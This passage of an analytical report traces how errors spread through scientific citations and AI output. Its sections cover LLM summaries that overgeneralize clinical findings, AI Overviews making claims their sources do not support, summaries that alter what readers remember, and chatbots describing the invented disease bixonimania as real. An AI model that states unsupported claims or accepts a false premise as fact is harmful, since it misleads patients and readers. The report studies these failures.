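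**Invention** covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. One subclaim was that beta amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle, which matters because a cause has to come before its effect. An early paper suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as stating that the deposits precede the formation of holes in the fibres. Greenberg calls this conversion of hypothesis into fact "citation transmutation". In this report's terms, it begins with an omitted qualifier, the word "may".

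Better access to the source would not always have prevented this. One paper that turned the hypothesis into a fact introduced it with the words "our previous studies demonstrated", so its authors were misreporting their own work. Of the 37 citations that supported the subclaim about timing, nine led to papers that contained no statement about timing. Greenberg calls these dead end citations. *Micropublications* redraws one chain of this subclaim from Greenberg's network and likewise concludes that the papers at the base of that chain lack the expected supporting data.

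Other authors changed the meaning of a paper they cited. In one of the six critical papers, researchers had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supporting citation paths. In 17 citations, authors also made conference abstracts look like published papers, although abstracts are short and lack full methods and data.

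The same distortions appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. The agency released nine, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention. Of 23 citations to papers with data on the belief, 20 went to supportive papers, one acknowledged critical data, and two presented a critical paper as supportive. One proposal stated as fact that the build-up comes early, cited papers that had called this a hypothesis or a likelihood, and gave it as the reason for "our focused investigation" of beta amyloid. Nine proposals chosen for their relevance can't establish how common such errors are in grants generally. They show that reviewers approved funding for proposals with these errors, but not that the errors changed the decisions.

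### Whether citing a claim means believing it

A later paper, *Understanding belief using citation networks* (Greenberg, 2011), called citation "a powerful method for establishing belief." Greenberg measured each paper's authority with an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages, which looks only at the pattern of links. In a simulation where authors who supported the claim also cited comparable critical papers, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is good evidence that citation bias produced the one-sided pattern, but only indirect evidence that citation established belief, because the algorithm doesn't measure what readers thought.

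Greenberg read the statements as well as counting the links. An author who writes that beta amyloid injures muscle has asserted it in print, but may not believe it. Greenberg suggests that the belief may have spread as an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of relying on what they know themselves. Repeating an accepted claim can also make a paper easier to publish and a grant easier to win. If that explanation is right, some authors repeated the claim because it was useful to them, and the number of citations overstates how many were convinced.

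Researchers also cite many papers that had little influence on their work. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed researchers about how much particular references had influenced their own recent papers, and 53.6% of the references had at most a minor influence. The share with a major influence was higher for famous papers, but still only about 21% for those with 10,000 citations. However, the survey asked about influence on research choices, and a researcher can believe a background claim that had no effect on a study's design.

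Leung and colleagues wrote that the way papers cited the opioid letter contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears of addiction. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers persuade doctors. That is plausible, but the study counted papers and did not measure doctors' opinions or prescriptions. Citations of the letter rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, so marketing could have increased both the citations and the prescribing. In 2007 the drug's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, so doctors were also hearing the claim from the people selling the drug.

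Authors eventually repeated the claim less readily. Leung and colleagues found that approving citations had become much less common in recent years, even before the journal acted. The journal did not act until 2017, when it placed a note above the letter warning that others had "heavily and uncritically cited" it, as Retraction Watch's *NEJM issues unusual warning for readers* describes.

Another weakness of the amyloid study is that it depends heavily on one person's judgment. Greenberg decided which papers counted as critical and what each statement meant. A second neurologist checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. Greenberg had also taken a side in the scientific dispute, arguing against the beta amyloid theory in a review published the same year, *Inclusion Body Myositis* (2009). A reader who accepts the theory might classify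 some papers differently, and Greenberg concedes that it is open to interpretation whether a few affected fibres "confirm" the claim. The examples of invention are stronger evidence because anyone can compare the two sentences.

Other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which a paper questioning the operation's benefit had only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traced claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, to find citation chains ending in a document that either gives no source for the claim or doesn't contain it. Researchers tend to build such networks around claims they already doubt, so these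 cases show that the pattern recurs but not what share of accepted claims it affects.

Nobody appears to have independently recoded the amyloid papers. *Distortions in Scientific Literature* (Dong, Huang and Zhou, 2018) repeated the analysis using Greenberg's existing network. Its abstract wrongly describes the network as Alzheimer's research, when the papers were about a muscle disease. Nine years earlier, a commentary on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, had similarly placed the damaged muscles in Alzheimer's patients. The later error may be a copy, but beta amyloid is so closely associated with Alzheimer's disease that two writers could easily have made the mistake independently.

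## Errors in machine summaries and what readers remember

Medical researchers measure how often authors misquote a source by comparing each quotation with the cited work. The same comparison works for machine summaries and is easier to repeat, because a model can summarize the same paper as many times as needed.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Most were summaries of abstracts, and the other 600 were of full articles about clinical studies. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

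Peters and Chin-Yee wanted to know whether the summaries gave results a wider scope than the originals did. They coded a text's conclusions as generalized if they included any of these:

- a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no number or word such as "many" to limit it ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, because the past tense ties a result to the people in the study
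- advice on what to do, such as a recommendation that patients with a condition should get a certain therapy

They coded all other conclusions as restricted. A summary overgeneralized if it had a generalized conclusion and the original did not. In one abstract, for example, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and left out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

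Two people coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing which came from a machine, and agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower among raters of human quotation errors, averaging 0.73, probably because it is easier to agree on a verb's tense than on whether a source supports a claim.

The models differed most clearly on the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many texts in each set of 100 had a generalized conclusion, first when the model was asked only for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

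| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Subtracting the 20 originals gives the range of 26% to 73% that Peters and Chin-Yee report for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model they tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, helped. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature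 of 0 than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because summaries from the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized. Neither did those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the originals contained, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralize. ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the originals just met the usual threshold for statistical significance and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's just missed it, but neither would meet the stricter threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis.

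In all three model families, newer versions mostly did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this is because companies train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. All ten models are now out of date, so the table records results from 2024 and early 2025.

### How much broadening is an error

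The coding does not quite measure summary errors. "Wearing earplugs at night added 25 minutes of sleep" would probably be coded as restricted because it is in the past tense and gives no advice, even though it doesn't mention the hospital. One of the paper's examples of overgeneralization is a summary stating that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat. The abstract had said this in the past tense, and many readers would not consider the change an error.

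Scientists broaden their own claims too. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion, including 88 of the 100 in general science but only 20 of the 100 in medicine. The models could therefore add few more in general science. With the simple request, 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of those abstracts had generalized conclusions, as did 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's. The large increases came from medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense, so some of the measured effect is a change from one field's style to another's.

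Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the machine summaries of the 100 full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of an event, its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, are 4.85 times as high. If 20% of human summaries had a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of 55%, so the machine summaries would be just under three times as likely to have one, not 4.85 times. The figure also combines models with very different results. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its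 API, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

The comparison also used unusually strong human writers, since *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other doctors. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate. The gap also depends on what the researchers measure. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists graded summaries of headache research by a colleague and by three models about as old as those above. The human summaries scored only slightly higher overall. The specialists picked out the human summary 64% of the time, and some noticed that a model had wrongly described its summary as a systematic review.

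Peters and Chin-Yee argue that a summary should keep the scope of the original text, because its authors may have held back from a broader claim for lack of evidence. A defender of the models could object that broadening is part of the purpose of a summary for the public, since someone who asks about a diabetes drug wants to know whether it works, not what happened to one group of patients over 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generic statements can make science easier to understand and that many are justified by the evidence. They did not judge whether the broader claims in the summaries were true.

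The reply is stronger if readers take generics more broadly than scientists intend. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople and scientists to interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". This sentence doesn't specify how many patients benefit, or which ones. Laypeople judged such statements more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did. A scientist may write the statin statement with the trial patients in mind, while a reader may take it to apply to anyone who takes statins.

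Two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated the statements even higher. A claim that has lost its qualifier may therefore be broadened even more easily when a language model writes the next summary. Peters and colleagues measured how the models interpreted sentences, but did not follow a claim through a chain of summaries.

### Checking Google's answers against the pages they cite

AI Overviews are the machine-written answers that Google puts above its search results. Because they link to the pages they cite, researchers can use them to check newer systems on a large scale. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the queries, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers saved each overview and the pages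 it cited.

They then split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check on their own. "Hospital patients who wore earplugs slept 25 minutes longer" contains at least three: the people were hospital patients, those who wore earplugs slept longer, and the difference was 25 minutes. A page might support the first two claims but give a different number for the third, and checking each claim separately shows which part is wrong.

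Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the cited pages and found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported. The page contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims, and the text that their software retrieved did not address another 7.0%. They call the most common failure "omission", meaning that the page lacks the claim, not that the summary leaves something out.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The model may have learned it in training or taken it from a page that the overview doesn't cite, or the cited page may contain it in a part that the software failed to retrieve. Only the 4.1% clearly conflict with a source, and even then the source could be wrong. A supported claim can also be false, because a mistake copied from the cited page passes the test. An overview whose only fault is a missing qualifier passes too.

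This audit therefore comes closer to measuring the rate of fresh errors (M) than the share wrong (w). The 16.9% error rate for human quotations in medicine is closer to w and counts errors per quotation, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether machines or people are more accurate.

If 11% of claims are unsupported, more than one overview in nine contains an unsupported claim. The audit produced roughly 7,600 overviews, with about 13 claims in each. If unsupported claims were spread at random, 78% of overviews would contain at least one, and 42% would contain at least one that conflicts with its source. Errors probably cluster in particular overviews, which would make the true shares lower.

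Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claims, so citing better websites might not solve the problem. The sites that overviews cited were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results. Aral and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, but they used broad categories of credibility, while Xu and colleagues used a numerical score for each site.

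### The medical audit

Many trending searches are about sport and entertainment, where a mistake usually does little harm. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote grading criteria for each question. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

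Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The typical question has 12 criteria. Because there were more than 41,000 criteria, Agnoli and colleagues used the model GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

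The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), which measured whether they included the steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expected. The physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim for some questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it.

An overview can score poorly without being mostly wrong, because it loses points for whatever it leaves out, and the average one was only 283 words long. HealthBench questions are also longer and more conversational than ordinary searches, and some come from exchanges of several messages. An incomplete answer may not be a summary error, since the cited pages may have lacked the same information. The 22.2% is more worrying, because those overviews contained something a physician had specifically warned against.

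Agnoli and colleagues also used a program to check whether the pages cited in the overviews supported the statements they were cited for. After correcting for the program's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

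This looks far worse than the 89% support in the general audit partly because the two audits counted different things. Agnoli and colleagues found about seven statements per overview, so each statement was roughly 40 words long and probably contained several atomic claims. If each contained four, and 11% of claims were unsupported at random, about 37% of statements would have at least one unsupported part, close to the 43% that Agnoli and colleagues found. The harder questions may account for some of the remaining gap. Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

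The accuracy of an overview was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. If unsupported statements were usually false, overviews with many of them should have scored lower on accuracy. Automated graders produced both measures, and the graders' mistakes could be hiding a weak relationship. Still, a reader who checks an overview against its sources can't assume the medical advice is correct just because the sources support it.

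### What people remember after reading a wrong summary

Most readers don't check a summary against its sources. In a randomized experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Google's choice of when to show the overviews therefore cannot fully explain the low click rates that Pew observed.

Someone who witnessed an event should be better able to judge a summary of it, because they can compare the summary with their own memory. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* with an animated road accident. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the 25-second clip, in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clip's two versions differ mainly in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign.

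The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. Each model summarized each clip five times, giving 20 summaries. Every summary had between 7 and 21 errors, and 60% contained additions such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

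That is a remarkable failure on such a simple clip, but the test covered only two models, one prompt and essentially one scene. Describing a video also differs from summarizing text, so the result doesn't measure how often summaries of articles contain errors.

In the experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 questions with two options each. The researchers had edited the machine summaries so that some people read about the sign they had seen and others read about the wrong one. Of those given an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly identified the sign, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one. Participants remembered other details well. For example, 96.6% of answers about whether the scene took place by day or by night were correct.

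The difference of 39 percentage points combines the effects of misleading summaries, which could lower the score, and accurate ones, which could raise it by reminding people of a sign they had forgotten. The result also doesn't show that false memories replaced true ones, because people could have given the same wrong answer for other reasons. Some may never have noticed the sign and trusted the summary. Others may have remembered the sign, noticed the conflict and decided that the text was more reliable than their memory.

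The timing may have made the effect larger. SmarterArticles traces the design to experiments that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published in 1978, in which 1,242 people saw slides of an accident and some later received false information about the sign. The false information distorted their memory more when they received it just before the memory test than immediately after the slides. In the new experiment, people also read the summary just before the test.

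Because the researchers planted the error, they could show that the wrong sign in the text caused the wrong answers. But they did not test the models' own most common serious error, which was leaving out the collision. A person who saw the car hit someone may well remember it even if the summary omits it, but someone who has only the summary would not learn that there had been an accident. False details can therefore mislead even people who know the source, while omissions probably do most of their harm to people who don't.

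An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. People who read the misleading summary formed slightly more than those in the control and honest groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

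With about 36 people in each group, that experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't contradict the road-sign experiment. The conversation itself may also matter. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a simulated witness interview about a robbery in which the chatbot asked a question that assumed the robbers had arrived by car, then told the witness that their answer was correct and repeated the false detail. A summary usually states an error once and does not respond to the reader.

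Distrusting AI may protect people less than they expect. In *First Impressions* (2026), people made judgments using both AI summaries and user reviews. They said they trusted the reviews more and would side with them if the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. A warning that a summary may be wrong would not help much if readers already believe that and are influenced anyway.

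### From one wrong answer to a lasting belief

A wrong answer straight after reading is only weak evidence of what someone will believe a month later. Some false memories do last. The 2024 paper on witness interviews cites earlier research in which 29.2% of people had false memories a week after being asked misleading questions. But those errors came from questions about an event, not from a summary, and a week is short compared with the years that doctors heard addiction to prescribed opioids was rare.

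AI summaries can change people's attitudes as well as their memories. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which summaries on mock search pages changed both attitudes and support for policies. To show that a summary error had become a public belief, researchers would have to give some people an accurate summary and others a wrong one, let them go back to their usual reading, and question both groups months later. They would also need to ask participants whom they had told, since people can repeat a claim after forgetting where it came from.

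## Bixonimania, an invented disease that chatbots described as real

A real summary error is hard to trace because nobody knows in advance where it will appear. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, avoided this problem by inventing a disease. In 2024 she and her colleagues published descriptions of a skin condition called bixonimania on the web, then asked chatbots about it. Because the team had made up the word, any later use of it probably came, directly or indirectly, from their posts.

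Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from teaching. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few students, and few people in AI, understood where language models get their data. She wanted an example she could trace through the whole system, and she expected it to enter through Common Crawl, a non-profit organization's archive of web pages that AI companies use for training.

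### Two blog posts and two preprints

The name first appeared in March 2024 in a post on Medium, a blogging site where anyone can publish. The team put two posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The article draws on a report in *Nature* by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker.

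The team submitted the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April, and it went online on 26 April. It presents bixonimania as a pink discoloration of the eyelids that may be linked to blue light and affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May, two days after submission. It describes a trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids pinker.

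The team planted clues that all this was fake. La Nación (2026) reports that Osmanovic Thunström deliberately gave the disease a ridiculous name, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. Both papers credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery"; Sideshow Bob is a villain in *The Simpsons*. The first paper also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise.

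Some clues were much easier to find than others. The first paper contains the sentence "this entire paper is made up", but only in the results section. The second has no such sentence, although its methods section mentions "fifty made-up individuals" and its title ends with "an r-BS design". There is no admission in either abstract. A specialist could have spotted that the second abstract refers to skin types Q and Z, when the scale it names runs from I to VI. Both abstracts also give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

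These two abstracts summarize their papers but omit the most important fact, that the disease is invented. A person or program that read only the abstracts would have needed some knowledge of skin or light to notice anything wrong.

### The first answers

Chatbots were describing the disease as real by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was "caused by excessive exposure to blue light", according to Smithsonian magazine. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The search assistant Perplexity put its prevalence at one person in 90,000, La Nación reports.

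Some of the team's questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Answers to questions that named it are weaker evidence that a model had encountered the word before, because a model that hadn't could have produced Copilot's answer by going along with the question. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence because nothing in the name suggests blue light, though the question might have mentioned it. The strongest evidence is an answer that supplies the name when the question did not, since a model is unlikely to produce "bixonimania" by chance.

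Such answers took some effort to get. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she ruled out other causes and brought up long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. She did not say how many times she tried this or how often the chatbot mentioned the disease.

Some retellings leave out these steps. In Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist*, ChatGPT confidently tells a reader who asks about discoloured eyelids that they have bixonimania, and gives Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000. La Nación attributes Copilot's "intriguing" line to Gemini as well. These small errors make the chatbots' answers look more alike than they were.

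### The citation in *Cureus*

On 27 November 2024 the fake disease reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal owned by Springer Nature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients at a hospital in Mullana, India, who had periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way, and they cited the second preprint.

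Most of that sentence could have come from the preprint's abstract, which also connects the condition to blue light. But the abstract calls for further research without mentioning any in progress, so the claim that research was under way looks like a new error. The classification as a form of POM is also odd, because the preprint describes pink eyelids, whereas Banchhor and colleagues define POM as brown or dark brown patches and recorded no pink ones in their patients. However, the preprint's title contains "periorbital hyperpigmentation", which is close to several synonyms they list for POM. Someone who had seen little more than the title could easily have made the connection.

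It is hard to believe that the scientists who cited the preprint had read its methods and funding sections carefully, but they may have read the abstract or skimmed the paper for a sentence about blue light. Smithsonian magazine concludes that they had not read it, because they would otherwise have realized that it was fake. The famous line about the entire paper being made up appears only in the other preprint, so it is not evidence of whether they read this one.

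It is even less clear how the authors found the preprint. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, states as fact that human researchers spread the disease by "relying on AI-generated outputs." That may be true, but they could also have found the preprint through an ordinary web search for blue light and dark circles, or through a colleague's suggestion. The reference gives the correct title, authors and web address, so it can't be used to tell these possibilities apart. Only the citing authors' search histories, chat logs or early drafts could settle the question.

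*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after *Nature* contacted it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says the editorial staff had lost confidence in the "accuracy or provenance of the work." It does not identify the other two references or allege that the authors used AI. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

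Tangermann writes of "several papers" that mentioned bixonimania, but the notice covers only one. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that reviewers stopped other manuscripts that cited the disease, but acknowledges that there is no way to know. The one confirmed citation shows that a fake can get past authors, reviewers and editors, but not how often this happens.

### The same question in March 2026

Nearly two years after the first answers, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it described the disease as real, according to Tangermann.

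The first answer is impressive because *Nature* did not publish its account of the hoax until April. The model may have based the answer on clues in the preprints, or on how little else had been written about the disease. The answer may have reversed because chatbot output is partly random, because a search can return different pages on different days, or because OpenAI had updated the system in between.

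Two answers are too few to tell these explanations apart, or to show whether ChatGPT had improved. If it gave the sceptical answer 80% of the time, two independent attempts would still conflict 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). To measure progress, someone would have to ask fixed versions of the model the same question many times and count the sceptical answers from each.

OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. That may be true in general, but it doesn't explain the reversal. Google told reporters that it had always been open about generative AI's limitations, and that Gemini recommends consulting a professional on sensitive matters such as medical advice. That recommendation helps users who follow it, but a doctor would first have to correct the false diagnosis. According to OpenAI figures cited by La Nación, more than 230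 million people ask health questions every week.

La Nación also reports that other assistants had become sceptical, but the answers from Copilot and Perplexity still suggested a real condition that doctors had yet to accept. Copilot's described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognized diagnosis, and Perplexity's described it as an emerging term.

### Retrieval or training

Osmanovic Thunström set out to show how claims enter models through training data, but the speed of the first answers suggests that they came from retrieval instead. The first post went up in March 2024, and chatbots were repeating the claim in April. A few weeks is very little time for a company to collect data, train a model and test it before release.

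The dates also show that the chatbots needed little material. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* went online on the morning of 26 April, so any answer from earlier in the month must have relied on the blog posts, unless the model simply accepted the question's premise. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blog posts to have too few mentions to matter, and was surprised that the chatbots picked them up "immediately". She also noted that commercial models take in information from the internet in real time, which fits retrieval better than training.

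By 2026 both routes were open. The preprints had been online for almost two years and the *Cureus* paper for more than one, which was enough time for them to enter the training corpora of newer models. The following tests could separate the two routes:

| Test | Result if the claim came through retrieval | Result if the model learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model with web search turned off | It no longer links the name to eyelids or blue light | It still does |
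| Ask two models with search on, one with training data ending before March 2024 and one with later data | Both describe the disease | Only the later model does |
| Check which pages the system fetched for its answer | They include the team's posts or texts based on them | They don't mention the disease |
| Remove the pages from the web and ask again | The description disappears once search engines update | It remains until the company changes the model |

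The results might be mixed, because a model can both learn a claim in training and find it through search. Testers would also have to avoid mentioning eyelids or blue light in their questions.

Particular words and numbers can also help trace an answer to its source, much as misprints do in reference lists. Neither preprint uses the term "periorbital melanosis", so a chatbot that calls bixonimania a form of it has probably drawn on the *Cureus* paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, and answers with this term would support that view. Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000 matches the first preprint's abstract and does not appear in the second preprint. But it may have come from a blog post, since one was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

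OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the chatbots' answers were "a direct consequence of their training data and response generation processes". The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated. If the news reports it summarizes don't support the claim about training data, the claim is an error introduced by the summary.

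The third test in the table has become difficult to run. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then, news stories had explained the hoax, so a search assistant that answers correctly today may have found one of them. Older models with search turned off would give a clearer result, where companies still offer them.

### An easy test with real side effects

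An invented word is easy to trace, but it also makes chatbots unusually likely to fail the test, because almost nothing else on the web covered the subject until the hoax became public. The same was true of the hot dog ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how chatbots handle subjects with little coverage, such as rare diseases and newly coined terms, than of how they handle common ailments.

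The experiment also had no control term. The team could have made up a second disease, published nothing about it and asked the same questions. If chatbots had described that one as "intriguing and relatively rare" too, Copilot's answer about bixonimania would show only that it accepts whatever a user mentions. This is plausible, because a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, listed by the fact-checking site Lenz, found that some leading AI systems repeat false health information when it is presented in realistic medical language.

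Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team had consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as possible. A mild eyelid condition was a fairly safe choice, but it still carried some risk. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most people recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection who believed this could delay treatment by two weeks.

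The team could have limited the risk by withdrawing the preprints once chatbots had repeated the claim, or by adding a clear notice to the abstracts. Either step would have ended the experiment before the *Cureus* citation, one of its most striking results. But that result harmed people who had not agreed to take part. The journal retracted Banchhor and colleagues' study of 250 real patients, whose measurements did not depend on the sentence about bixonimania, which a correction could have removed. The journal argued that three irrelevant references cast doubt on the rest of the paper, though its notice reports no errors in the patient data.

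## References to papers that do not exist

Banchhor and colleagues cited a real preprint about an invented disease, so a suspicious editor could have opened it. Editors can't do this when the cited paper doesn't exist. However, a nonexistent reference is easier to judge than a summary error, because a checker only has to find out whether anyone published the work. In May 2026 two research teams used this advantage to check the reference lists of millions of papers.

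### Matching 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 million references from 2.5 million papers released between 2020 and 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

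The team looked only for titles that do not exist, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass. The matching had four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large database of papers. It matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removed references that were probably not to academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
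3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

The last rule avoids counting real works as nonexistent when Google Scholar lists them only because other papers cite them. But it also treats a nonexistent work as real once enough papers have cited it, so the count may miss the references that spread furthest.

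Some real works fail all four steps because the databases don't cover them or the software misreads the title. The unmatched share stayed fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as a baseline of ordinary errors and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was:

| Source | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
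|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

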